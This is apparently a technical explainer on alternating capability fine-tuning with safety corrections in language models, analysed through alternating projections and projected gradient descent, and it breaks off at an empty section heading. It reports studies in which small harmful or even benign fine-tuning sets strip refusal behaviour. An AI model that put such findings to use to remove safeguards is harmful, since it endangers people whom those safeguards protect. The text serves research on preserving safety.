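# When alternating between capability updates and safety corrections converges or fails

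## What is being alternated, and what counts as success?

Alternating safety training adapts a language model by switching between updates that improve its performance on a task and updates that move its parameters back toward safe behaviour. Engineers use it because adapting a model to new work often makes it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Whether this produces a model that is both capable and safe is partly an experimental question and partly a mathematical one, with a literature on projections that is much older than language models.

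### Parameters, losses and fine-tuning

A language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. We write $\theta$ for the whole list. Each setting of $\theta$ is a point in a space with billions of dimensions, and training moves $\theta$ through that space.

A loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on a set of examples. For language models it is usually the average of $-\log P_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the desired response, and $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives to that response. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a training step goes the other way:

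$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, on a smaller dataset and for a particular purpose. Most of the language-model experiments here use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains pairs of thin matrices. The product of each pair is the change to one of the model's weight matrices. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) notes that methods of this kind typically train less than 1% of the parameters. LoRA training can therefore reach only a small part of parameter space, and it can find a model that is both safe and capable only if one lies in that part.

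### Why trainers interleave corrections

Before release, developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers call models trained this way aligned. Later fine-tuning can undo much of that training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two aligned models for one pass over Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful test instructions that drew the worst harmfulness rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Harmful fine-tuning, where the data contains harmful examples, did far more damage. Ten such examples, costing under 20 cents, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share from 1.8% to 88.8%.

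Harmless data can come close to that. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models that had answered almost no harmful requests answered up to 85.7% of them after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. A few safety examples brought the refusals back. In the intermediate layers, the signal for refusal still grew from layer to layer after fine-tuning, but the signal for compliance grew more. If that account is right, a correction does not have to teach safety again from scratch, so corrections could be short and use little compute.

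Studies disagree about how much fine-tuning on harmless data damages safety by itself. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) cut unsafe responses from 16% to about 5% by choosing a better learning rate, batch size and gradient accumulation, without any safety data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness generally rose in the first one or two passes over the data and then fell, so their two 8-billion-parameter models ended roughly where they began. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, however, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found that harmfulness rose in every case and stayed up. An alternating method should therefore have to beat well-tuned ordinary fine-tuning.

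The simplest remedy is to mix safety examples into the task data. Qi and colleagues tried this when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca. With 250, 500 and 1,000 safety examples, the harmfulness rate was 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1%, lower than the 31.8% without them but still well above the 5.5% before fine-tuning. Alternation instead gives each goal its own updates, so the trainer decides when to correct and how strongly.

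### Two regions in parameter space

Let the task loss $L_{\text{task}}(\theta)$ be the number that capability training lowers, measured on the task data, and the safety loss $L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$ the number that safety training lowers, measured on examples of safe responses. Choose a threshold for each, $\kappa$ and $\tau$. The capable set and the safe set are

$$\mathcal{C} = \{\theta : L_{\text{task}}(\theta) \le \kappa\}, \qquad \mathcal{S} = \{\theta : L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) \le \tau\}.$$

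A feasible point is a point in both sets, and the problem is feasible if at least one exists. If the sets don't intersect, the gap is the smallest distance between them.

A model with one parameter illustrates most of what can happen. Suppose the safety loss is $\theta^2$ with $\tau = 1$, and the task loss is $(\theta - 3)^2$ with $\kappa = 6.25$. The safe set is the interval from −1 to 1 and the capable set is the interval from 0.5 to 5.5, so values from 0.5 to 1 are feasible. Feasibility depends on the thresholds as much as on the model. If we require more capability by lowering $\kappa$ to 1, the capable set shrinks to the interval from 2 to 4, leaving a gap of 1 between it and the safe set.

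Some evidence suggests that real models have regions like these. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) pushed the weights of four open models in random directions and counted how often the models failed to refuse. Safety barely changed close to the aligned model and then collapsed abruptly further out, whereas capability declined gradually from the start. They named the flat region the safety basin. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the basin's width depends on the direction. A model could move far along the line joining the unaligned and aligned weights and stay safe, but only a short way in the direction that harmful fine-tuning takes.

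These pictures are slices along one or two directions out of billions, and they plot behaviour rather than safety loss. They support the idea of a safe region with an edge, but they do not show that the region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Much of the theory of alternating projections requires convexity. Because behaviour changes abruptly at the edge, a trainer who watches only the rate of harmful answers may get little warning before the model leaves the safe region.

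### The choices that distinguish methods

One choice is the schedule. *SPARD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) corrects after every task step, while *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) alternates long phases, with a default of 100 safety steps to 900 task steps. The longer the task phase, the further the model can move before the next correction.

Another choice is the correction itself. An exact projection moves $\theta$ to the nearest point of the safe set. For a large network this is out of reach in practice, since there is no formula for the boundary and finding the nearest point is a hard optimisation problem of its own. A linearised projection replaces the safety loss with its first-order approximation at the current point. The approximate safe set is then a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary, and the nearest point in it has a formula. If the safety loss exceeds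 $\tau$, the correction is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) - \tau}{\lVert \nabla L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) \rVert^2} \, \nabla L_{\text{safe}}(\theta),$$

and otherwise $\theta$ stays put. The crudest option is to take a few ordinary gradient steps on the safety loss.

In the one-parameter model, the parameter starts at $\theta = 3$, the best point for the task. The exact projection moves it to 1. The linearised projection moves it to about 1.67, where the safety loss is 2.78, which is still too high. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 only reaches 2.4. The linearised step falls short because the curve $\theta^2$ lies above its tangent, so the half-space is larger than the true safe set. If the loss curved the other way, the step could overshoot.

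Methods also differ in what they correct. The corrections above act on the parameters that the task step produces, while others act on the update, the change that fine-tuning makes to the parameters. Yang and colleagues penalise the part of the update that is perpendicular to the alignment direction. SafeLoRA, which Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested, projects the weight changes after LoRA training onto a subspace derived from the difference between the aligned and unaligned models. These two methods don't need safety examples, but they also don't check the safety loss at the final parameters.

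### Four outcomes

Two problems hide behind the phrase "safe and capable". The feasibility problem asks for any point in both sets. The constrained problem asks for the most capable of the safe models:

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) \le \tau.$$

In the one-parameter model, every point from 0.5 to 1 solves the feasibility problem, but only $\theta = 1$ solves the constrained one. A method that stops as soon as it is inside both sets can therefore stop at a worse point than $\theta = 1$.

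*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the constrained problem and then, as is common, replaces the constraint with a penalty, minimising $L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{safe}}$ for a chosen weight $\lambda$. In the one-parameter model, the minimum is at $\theta = 3/(1+\lambda)$, and the kind of success it represents depends only on $\lambda$.

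| $\lambda$ | Final $\theta$ | Safety loss (limit 1) | Task loss (limit 6.25) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | capable, not safe |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | the best safe model |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 5.76 | safe and capable, not the best |
| 9 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 7.29 | safe, not capable |

Ordinary gradient descent with a small learning rate settles in all four rows, so four claims need separate proof: that the iterates (the successive parameter settings) settle, that the limit is safe, that it is capable, and that it is the best safe model for the task. Huang and colleagues define convergence for Lisa as reaching a stationary point of the sum of the two losses, where the gradient of that sum is zero. This definition covers only the first claim, and the top row satisfies it despite lying outside the safe set.

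Training can also fail to settle when a good solution exists. If each task phase runs until the task loss reaches its minimum, and an exact projection follows, the parameter in the one-parameter model alternates between 3 and 1 forever. The result is the best safe model if training stops after a projection, but an unsafe one if it stops after a task phase.

Safety without new capability is easy to achieve, since the aligned model is already safe before fine-tuning. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, plain LoRA raised accuracy from 45.94% to 68.46%. The safest SafeLoRA version had a harmfulness rate of 2.50%, against 6.93% for LoRA, but its accuracy was only 49.73%. Another SafeLoRA version reached 67.78% accuracy with a harmfulness rate of 3.18%. Reporting only the safest version would have left out a model that was almost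 as safe and 18 percentage points more accurate.

### How experiments measure safety and capability

Capability usually means task accuracy, the share of test questions that the model answers correctly. Accuracy is most informative when compared with that of the aligned model before fine-tuning and the same model after plain fine-tuning. Open-ended datasets such as Alpaca have no standard accuracy score, so a judge model has to grade the answers.

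The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully. For a test set $\mathcal{H}$ of such requests,

$$\text{ASR}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the judge rates the model's response to } x \text{ unsafe}\big].$$

"Harmful score" and "harmfulness rate" usually mean the same kind of fraction, although a few papers also use "harmfulness score" for an average rating from 1 to 5. The judges differ a good deal.

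| Work | Judge | What counts as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-4, rating from 1 to 5 | a rating of 5 |
| SPARD, by Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, rating from 1 to 5 | any rating above 2 |
| Huang and colleagues | a moderation model | any response that it flags |
| Peng and colleagues | a keyword search | no refusal phrase in the response |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | any response that it flags |

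An answer rated 4 is a successful attack in the second row but not in the first, so percentages from different papers are hardly comparable. The judges also make mistakes. Peng and colleagues noticed that an unaligned model sometimes repeated its safety instructions, and that the keyword search counted this as a refusal. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found the opposite error. A model that they had trained on multiple-choice questions replied to harmful requests with single letters, and Llama Guard marked many of those replies unsafe. Results also vary by chance. Fraser and colleagues repeated one fine-tuning set-up with different random seeds and got harmfulness rates from 0.73 to 0.82, a wider gap than some of the differences that papers report between methods.

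The safety loss differs from all of these measures. It depends on how probable the model finds particular safe responses to particular prompts, while the attack success rate depends on what the model itself writes in response to new prompts. Training uses the loss because it has a gradient, and the safe set therefore has the same limits as the loss. The choice of safety examples also matters, because the developer's original alignment data is often not public and the trainer has to use a substitute. In their study of trade-offs, Chen and colleagues compared two substitutes with the same prompts but different answers. The substitute whose answers came from the same model as the original data preserved the original training better at every positive penalty weight, although both were general instruction sets rather than collections of refusals.

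A model can also reach a low loss on safety data and still give many harmful answers. Huang and colleagues trained a Llama-2 model only on safe responses until its loss on them was almost zero, but the moderation model still flagged about 34% of its answers to unseen malicious prompts.

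## When do alternating projections satisfy two compatible convex goals?

The method of alternating projections searches for a point that two sets share by moving to the nearest point in one set, then to the nearest point in the other, and repeating. To apply it to safety training, we model the task update as an exact projection onto the capable set and the safety correction as an exact projection onto the safe set. Exact projections aren't possible in real networks, but under this model, if the sets are convex and overlap, we can prove that alternation converges to a shared point and calculate how long it takes.

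### The method and its history

Discs, half-spaces and planes are convex, since they contain the whole straight line between any two of their points, but a ring is not. The safe set is convex whenever the safety loss is a convex function, one whose graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. The squared error of a linear model is convex, but the loss of a deep network generally isn't. A set is closed if it includes its own boundary. Every point has exactly one nearest point in a closed convex set, so the projections $P_{\mathcal{C}}$ and $P_{\mathcal{S}}$ are well defined, and one cycle is

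$$\theta_{k+1} = P_{\mathcal{S}}\big(P_{\mathcal{C}}(\theta_k)\big).$$

In the one-parameter model, the capable set runs from 0.5 to 5.5 and the safe set from −1 to 1. A parameter that starts at 3 moves to 1 and stays there, because 1 is in both sets. It alternated endlessly between 3 and 1 when each task phase ran to the minimum of the task loss, because that projects onto the single point 3, which isn't safe. Stopping each task phase at the edge of the capable set removes the cycle.

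*About subtransversality of collections of sets* (2016) traces the idea of alternating projections to work by Schwarz in 1869. John von Neumann proved that for two closed subspaces (lines, planes and their higher-dimensional counterparts through the origin), the iterates converge to the point of the intersection nearest the start, as Censor and Zaknoon recount in *Algorithms and Convergence Results of Projection Methods for Inconsistent Feasibility Problems* (2018). Bregman proved that cyclic projections onto any finite number of closed convex sets with a common point converge to such a point. Gubin, Polyak and Raik followed in 1967 with conditions for fast convergence, and also covered sets with no common point, where the iterates settle into a cycle.

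### Why the iterates converge

In finite dimensions the proof is short. Let $z$ be a feasible point and let $p$ be the projection of $\theta$ onto either set. The angle at $p$ between the directions to $\theta$ and to $z$ is at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, some point on the line from $p$ to $z$ would be closer to $\theta$ than $p$ is, and by convexity that point would belong to the set. An angle of at least 90 degrees gives

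$$\lVert p - z \rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert \theta - z \rVert^2 - \lVert \theta - p \rVert^2 .$$

So a projection never increases the distance to any feasible point, and it reduces the squared distance by at least the squared length of the move. A sequence is Fejér monotone with respect to a set if it never moves farther from any point of that set.

Convergence follows from this inequality. The squared lengths of all the moves add up to at most $\lVert \theta_0 - z \rVert^2$, so the moves shrink to zero. The iterates also stay within a bounded region, so some subsequence converges to a point $\bar\theta$. Since consecutive iterates lie in alternate sets and the distance between them tends to zero, $\bar\theta$ belongs to both sets. The inequality therefore also holds with $z = \bar\theta$, so the distance from the iterates to $\bar\theta$ never increases. Because this distance tends to zero along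 the subsequence, it tends to zero along the whole sequence.

This argument does not require the losses to fall at every step. A safety correction can raise the task loss and still bring the parameters closer to every feasible model, so a drop in accuracy after a correction is not by itself a sign of failure.

Convergence usually takes infinitely many cycles. *Necessary conditions for linear convergence of iterated expansive, set-valued mappings* (Luke, Teboulle and Nguyen, 2018) shows that, for two closed convex sets with a common point, alternating projections started in one of the sets either reach a common point in the first cycle or do not reach one in any finite number of cycles. In practice, the trainer has to choose a tolerance and work out how many cycles it takes to meet it.

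### How the angle sets the speed

Suppose the two sets are lines that cross at an angle $\gamma$, and the parameters start on one line at distance $d$ from the crossing. Projecting them onto the other line forms a right-angled triangle with hypotenuse $d$, so their new distance from the crossing is $d\cos\gamma$. Each full cycle of two projections multiplies the distance by $\cos^2\gamma$.

| Angle between the lines | Factor per cycle | Cycles to cut the error a thousandfold |
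|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 5 |
| 30° | 0.75 | 25 |
| 5° | 0.9924 | 906 |
| 1° | 0.9997 | about 22,700 |

All of these rates are linear, meaning the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per cycle. At small angles, halving the angle roughly quadruples the number of cycles needed. Two goals at right angles don't disturb each other, but when the goals are nearly parallel lines, each projection undoes most of the progress the other made.

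Subspaces of higher dimension meet at several angles. The long-run convergence rate is again the squared cosine of the smallest non-zero angle, called the Friedrichs angle (Fält and Giselsson, 2023, *Generalized alternating projections on manifolds and convex sets*). The error along wider angles shrinks much faster, so a run can improve quickly at first and then appear to stall while it is still converging.

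Overshooting can speed up convergence. A relaxed projection can continue past the nearest point along the same line, moving up to twice the distance to that point in total. For two subspaces, Fält and Giselsson give the best rate for this family of methods as $(1-\sin\gamma)/(1+\sin\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the Friedrichs angle. At 5 degrees, that cuts the 906 cycles to about 40. But the best amount of overshoot depends on the angle, which a trainer usually won't know.

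### When the sets only touch

Convergence can be far slower than any of this. Let the capable set be the horizontal axis and the safe set a disc of radius 1 that rests on it, with its centre at $(0, 1)$. The only feasible point is the origin. From a point $(x_k, 0)$ on the axis, the projection onto the disc moves straight towards the centre until it reaches the circle, and the projection back onto the axis keeps only the horizontal coordinate. The result is

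$$x_{k+1} = \frac{x_k}{\sqrt{1 + x_k^2}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{x_{k+1}^2} = \frac{1}{x_k^2} + 1 .$$

Starting at $x_0 = 1$ gives $x_k = 1/\sqrt{k+1}$. The error is 0.1 after 99 cycles, 0.01 after 9,999 and 0.001 after 999,999, so each further decimal place takes about a hundred times as many cycles. Ochiai, Sekiguchi and Waki (2021) show in *Exact Convergence Rates of Alternating Projections for Nontransversal Intersections* that the exact rate for a line and a smooth curved set depends on how flat the boundary is where they touch. If the boundary follows $y = x^4$ instead of a circle, the error falls as $k^{-1/6}$ by their formula, and reaching 0.001 takes about $4 \times 10^{16}$ cycles.

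Touching sets can arise naturally when a trainer wants the most capable safe model. If the trainer sets the task threshold $\kappa$ to the lowest task loss that any safe model achieves, the capable set meets the safe set only at its edge. This choice can therefore create the geometry in which alternating projections are slowest.

The distance to a feasible point is a strict measure, though. At $(x, 0)$ the distance to the disc is only $\sqrt{1+x^2} - 1$, or about $x^2/2$ for small $x$. It falls below 0.001 after roughly 500 cycles, when the parameters are still about 0.045 from the origin. A trainer who cares only about how badly the model violates the safety constraint could stop about two thousand times sooner than one who needs the parameters within 0.001 of the origin.

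### The condition that restores a linear rate

A common solution guarantees convergence, but not at a useful speed. In *Analysis of the convergence rate for the cyclic projection algorithm*, Borwein, Li and Yao (2013) studied sets defined by convex polynomial inequalities, with no assumption about how the sets meet. They proved that the error falls at least as fast as $1/k^{\rho}$, where $\rho$ depends on the degree of the polynomials and the number of dimensions. For quadratic inequalities, their formula gives $\rho = 1/6$ in two dimensions and $\rho = 1/59{,}048$ in ten. Such a bound has no practical value for a model with billions of parameters.

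What restores a linear rate is linear regularity, which Luke and colleagues call subtransversality. It requires a constant $\mu$ such that every capable point $\theta$ satisfies

$$\operatorname{dist}(\theta, \mathcal{S} \cap \mathcal{C}) \;\le\; \mu \, \operatorname{dist}(\theta, \mathcal{S}).$$

Under this condition, a capable model that is nearly safe must be close to a model that is both safe and capable. The touching disc violates the condition because the left side is $x$ and the right side is only about $\mu x^2/2$, so no constant works as $x$ approaches zero.

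The inequality from the convergence proof turns this condition into a rate. Let $z$ be the feasible point nearest to $\theta$. Projecting $\theta$ onto the safe set moves it by $\operatorname{dist}(\theta, \mathcal{S})$, which is at least $1/\mu$ times its distance to $z$. The projection therefore multiplies the squared distance to the feasible points by at most $1 - 1/\mu^2$. For two lines, $\mu = 1/\sin\gamma$ and the factor is $\cos^2\gamma$, as before. Luke and colleagues also proved the converse, that if every run converges linearly with the same factor $c$ per cycle, the sets satisfy the condition with $\mu \le 1/(1-c)$. This means no weaker condition could guarantee a uniform linear rate.

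Two common situations satisfy the condition. Borwein and colleagues show that convergence is always linear when finitely many linear inequalities define the sets. It is also linear when there is some slack, meaning that the feasible region contains a ball of positive radius $r$. For starting points within distance $R$ of the ball's centre, the condition holds with $\mu = R/r$. In the disc example, raising the line by 0.01, so that it cuts through the disc, reduces the cycles needed to come within 0.001 of a feasible point from 999,999 to 212. Setting thresholds slightly looser than the best achievable can thus save a great deal of computation, but the resulting model is slightly worse.

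### Which feasible point the method finds

Von Neumann's guarantee that the limit is the common point nearest to the start holds for subspaces but not for convex sets in general. Suppose the sets are the half-planes $y \le 0$ and $x + y \le 0$, and the starting point is $(1, 2)$. The projections go to $(1, 0)$ and then to $(0.5, -0.5)$, which lies in both sets, so the method stops there. But the common point nearest to $(1, 2)$ is $(0, 0)$. This matters if staying close to the original model helps preserve abilities that neither loss measures.

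The method also does not look for the safe model with the lowest task loss. If the parameter in the one-parameter model starts at 0, where the safety loss is lowest, the projection onto the capable set moves it to 0.5. That point is also safe, so training ends there with a task loss of 6.25, compared with 4 for the best safe model. This starting point is the more realistic one because an aligned model starts inside the safe set. From there, the method lowers the task loss only as far as the threshold requires.

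Dykstra's algorithm records the displacement from each set's last projection and undoes it before projecting onto that set again, so the iterates converge to the common point nearest the start. In the half-plane example they approach $(0, 0)$, but the algorithm minimises distance from the starting model, not the task loss.

### When a training phase is itself a projection

In one setting, ordinary gradient descent performs an exact projection. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) studies this setting, in which a linear model has more parameters than independent training examples. A dataset with inputs $X$ and labels $y$ then has infinitely many perfect solutions, which form the flat set $\{\theta : X\theta = y\}$.

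The gradient of the squared error is $2X^\top(X\theta - y)$, a combination of the training inputs. Any direction $v$ that leads from one perfect solution to another satisfies $Xv = 0$ and so is perpendicular to every input. Gradient descent therefore never drifts sideways along the solution set. If it runs to convergence, it arrives at the solution closest to where it began:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + X^{+}(y - X\theta),$$

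where $X^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $X$. With a single training example, one gradient step of the right length is enough. That special case is the Kaczmarz method of 1937, which solves a system of linear equations by projecting onto one equation at a time.

Suppose a model has two parameters, with one task example that requires $\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 2$ and one safety example that requires $\theta_2 = 0$. Starting from $(0, 0)$, training on the task moves the parameters to $(1, 1)$, and training on safety then moves them to $(1, 0)$. The next two cycles end at $(1.5, 0)$ and $(1.75, 0)$. The two constraint lines cross at 45 degrees at the solution, $(2, 0)$, and each cycle halves the distance to it. The model converges to fitting both examples even though each phase trains on only one.

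Continual learning, the study of models that train on a sequence of tasks, calls the loss that reappears on earlier data forgetting. Evron and colleagues defined it as the average squared error on all the datasets seen so far, and scaled the problem so that the error starts at no more than 1. They assumed that some solution fits every dataset. For two datasets in alternation, the worst possible forgetting after $k$ phases is approximately

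$$\frac{1}{2e(k-1)},$$

whatever the angle and the number of parameters. This is a stronger promise than the geometry of small angles seemed to allow, and the reason is the same as with the disc: when the solution sets are nearly parallel, a model far from the common solution can still fit both datasets well. After 100 phases the worst angle is about 5.7 degrees. There the parameters can still be 61% of the original distance from the solution, yet the squared error on the earlier dataset is at most 0.0037.

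The result depends on repeating the datasets. Evron and colleagues showed that a model can forget almost everything in a single pass over a long and badly chosen sequence. The bounds are also weaker for a fixed cycle of $T \ge 3$ datasets than for two, which matters if a developer has separate safety datasets for, say, refusals and privacy. Researchers have since improved several of these weaker bounds.

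*From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) removed the dependence on the number of parameters $d$ for datasets in random order. *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) then obtained the optimal rate of $1/k$ for the Kaczmarz method with randomly chosen equations. Two AI models found the proof. Gemini Deep Think spotted a link to functional analysis, and ChatGPT Pro completed the argument. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) gave a simpler proof and applied it to forgetting in continual linear regression.

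| Order of the datasets | Forgetting after $k$ phases, up to constants | Work |
|---|---|---|
| two in alternation | $1/k$ | Evron and colleagues, 2022 |
| $T \ge 3$ in a fixed cycle | at most $T^2/\sqrt{k}$ | Evron and colleagues, 2022 |
| $T \ge 3$ in a fixed cycle | at most $T^3/k$ | Kong and colleagues, cited by Evron and colleagues, 2025 |
| random | at most $d/k$ | Evron and colleagues, 2022 |
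| random | at most $1/\sqrt[4]{k}$ | Evron and colleagues, 2025 |
| random | at most $1/k$ | Schliserman and Koren, 2026 |

For fixed cycles, the powers of $T$ describe the worst case, and a particular collection of datasets may do much better. In *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method*, Yu and Diakonikolas (2026) analysed datasets of one example each and replaced those powers with a measure of how strongly the examples correlate. If the inputs are all at right angles or all parallel, a single cycle solves the system. Their bound also depends on the order of the examples, which suggests that a trainer with several safety datasets could benefit from ordering them well.

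Similar results hold for classification. *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (2023) studies linear classifiers trained with a penalty on the squared distance from the weights at the start of each phase. As the penalty strength approaches zero, each phase acts as a projection onto the set of weights that classify every example correctly with a fixed margin. Linear inequalities define that set, so linear regularity holds and the distance to the feasible set shrinks exponentially. In *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks*, Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues (2026) extended this correspondence between training and projection to a class of deep networks, but the sets there are not convex, and alternation can fail with as few as four parameters and two tasks.

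## What changes when the capability update is a gradient step?

In alternating projections, both phases move to the nearest point of a set and stop at its edge. In ordinary capability training, however, a task step lowers the task loss a little from wherever the parameters are, even if the model is already capable. If we replace the projection onto the capable set with a task step and keep the projection onto the safe set, the method solves the constrained problem instead of the feasibility problem.

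### Projected gradient descent

One cycle of projected gradient descent is

$$\theta_{k+1} = P_{\mathcal{S}}\big(\theta_k - \eta \, \nabla L_{\text{task}}(\theta_k)\big).$$

Halving both losses and both thresholds in the one-parameter model simplifies the arithmetic and leaves the two sets unchanged. The safety loss is then $\theta^2/2$ with $\tau = 0.5$, and the task loss is $(\theta-3)^2/2$ with $\kappa = 3.125$. With a learning rate of 0.1, each task step covers a tenth of the distance to 3. Starting from 0, the parameter moves to 0.3, 0.57, 0.813 and then 1.03, and the projection returns it to 1. After that, every task step moves it to 1.2 and every projection brings it back to 1, which has the lowest task loss of any safe model. Alternating projections from the same start ended at 0.5, the first capable point they reached.

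Alternating projections are a special case. If the task loss is half the squared distance to the capable set, its gradient is $\theta - P_{\mathcal{C}}(\theta)$, so a task step with a learning rate of 1 is exactly the projection onto the capable set. This loss is zero everywhere in the capable set, so it does not favor one capable model over another.

The guarantee requires a smooth task loss, meaning that there is a constant $\beta$ such that the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved. It also requires a closed convex safe set. Once $\theta_k$ is safe, the angle at $\theta_{k+1}$ between the directions to the unprojected point and to $\theta_k$ is at least 90 degrees. Combined with smoothness, this gives

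$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta_{k+1}) \;\le\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta_k) - \Big(\frac{1}{\eta} - \frac{\beta}{2}\Big)\lVert \theta_{k+1} - \theta_k \rVert^2 .$$

Any learning rate below $2/\beta$ therefore lowers the task loss in every cycle until the parameters stop moving. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) proves an inequality of this form for a reinforcement learning method. If the task loss is also convex, the parameters converge to a best safe model $\theta^*$ whenever one exists. For $\eta \le 1/\beta$, the task loss after $k$ cycles then exceeds the best safe value by at most $\lVert \theta_0 - \theta^* \rVert^2 / (2\eta k)$.

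The learning rate affects whether the method converges, but not which points it can converge to. A safe point $\theta^*$ is the projection of $\theta^* - \eta \nabla L_{\text{task}}(\theta^*)$ exactly when, for every safe point $z$,

$$-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{task}}(\theta^*)\cdot(z - \theta^*) \le 0 .$$

Dividing the condition by $\eta$ removes the learning rate from it. The remaining condition means that no direction into the safe set lowers the task loss to first order, so if the loss is convex, $\theta^*$ is a constrained minimiser. A learning rate above $2/\beta$ can still prevent the method from reaching $\theta^*$. For example, if the task loss were lowest at 0.5, well inside the safe set, a learning rate of 2.5 could make the parameter alternate between 1 and −0.25 forever.

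So the limit is always safe, but capable only if the best safe model meets the task threshold. If we lower $\kappa$ to 0.5, the capable set shrinks to the interval from 2 to 4, and projected gradient descent still converges to 1. The method never uses $\kappa$, so the trainer has to compare the final task loss with $\kappa$ to check whether the limit is capable. When the two goals conflict, the limit also lies on the edge of the safe set, so it has no safety margin.

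### Projecting onto a half-space instead

A neural network needs the linearised projection instead. Let $\theta^+$ be the parameters after a task step, and let $\ell$ and $g$ be the safety loss and its gradient at $\theta^+$, with $\ell > \tau$. The linearised projection maps $\theta^+$ to the nearest point in the half-space where $\ell + g \cdot (\theta - \theta^+) \le \tau$.

To reach it, a move $\delta$ has to satisfy $g \cdot \delta \le -(\ell - \tau)$. A move of a given length lowers $g \cdot \delta$ the most when it points directly against $g$, and it then lowers it by $\lVert g \rVert \lVert \delta \rVert$. The shortest sufficient move therefore has length $(\ell - \tau)/\lVert g \rVert$, and the correction is

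$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta^+ - \frac{\ell - \tau}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\, g .$$

Computing the correction requires evaluating the safety loss and its gradient once each. The correction can be very large when the gradient is small, so Chen and colleagues cap the correction's size in SPARD.

For a convex safety loss, the correction never reaches the interior of the safe set. A convex function lies on or above its tangent, so

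$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; \ell + g \cdot (\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta^+) = \tau ,$$

with equality only if the loss is linear along the path. The half-space contains the whole safe set, however, so the correction still moves the parameters closer to every safe point, and repeating it closes the remaining distance quickly. In the one-parameter model, the correction replaces $\theta$ with $(\theta + 1/\theta)/2$. Starting from 2, the results are 1.25, 1.025 and 1.0003.

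Each correction roughly squares a small error, both in the example and much more generally. *Inexact alternating projections on nonconvex sets* (Drusvyatskiy and Lewis, 2018) proves that near the constraint set, the linearised projection differs from the exact one in proportion to the squared distance to the set. The proof assumes twice-differentiable constraints whose gradients at the boundary are linearly independent, which for a single constraint means a non-zero gradient.

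But in training, a new task step follows each correction. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one correction per task step, the parameter settles at about 1.22 before each correction and about 1.02 after it, so the model stays slightly unsafe however long training continues.

| Correction after each task step | $\theta$ before | $\theta$ after | Safety loss after (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact projection | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
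| one linearised projection | 1.22 | 1.02 | 0.520 |
| two linearised projections | 1.20 | 1.0001 | 0.5001 |
| one linearised projection, aimed at $\tau = 0.48$ | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| one gradient step, learning rate 0.1 | 1.58 | 1.42 | 1.010 |

The violation depends mostly on the size of the task step. Cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the violation from about 0.02 to 0.0002, because it grows with the square of the step's length. Aiming at a slightly stricter threshold also works, but choosing the right margin requires knowing the curvature. The last row fails for a different reason. A fixed gradient step does not depend on the threshold, so the parameter settles where the two steps cancel, and that point depends on the ratio of the learning rates.

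In theory, a decreasing learning rate removes the permanent violation. *Stochastic subgradient for composite optimization with functional constraints* (2022) analyses nearly the same loop, which takes a noisy step on the objective and then corrects for one randomly chosen constraint. The correction is a step Polyak proposed in 1969, which for a single constraint has the form of the linearised projection. For convex problems, the paper proves convergence rates that are optimal for this class of methods. When the objective is strongly convex, it also derives rules for when to switch from a constant to a decreasing step size.

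### Taking one kind of step at a time

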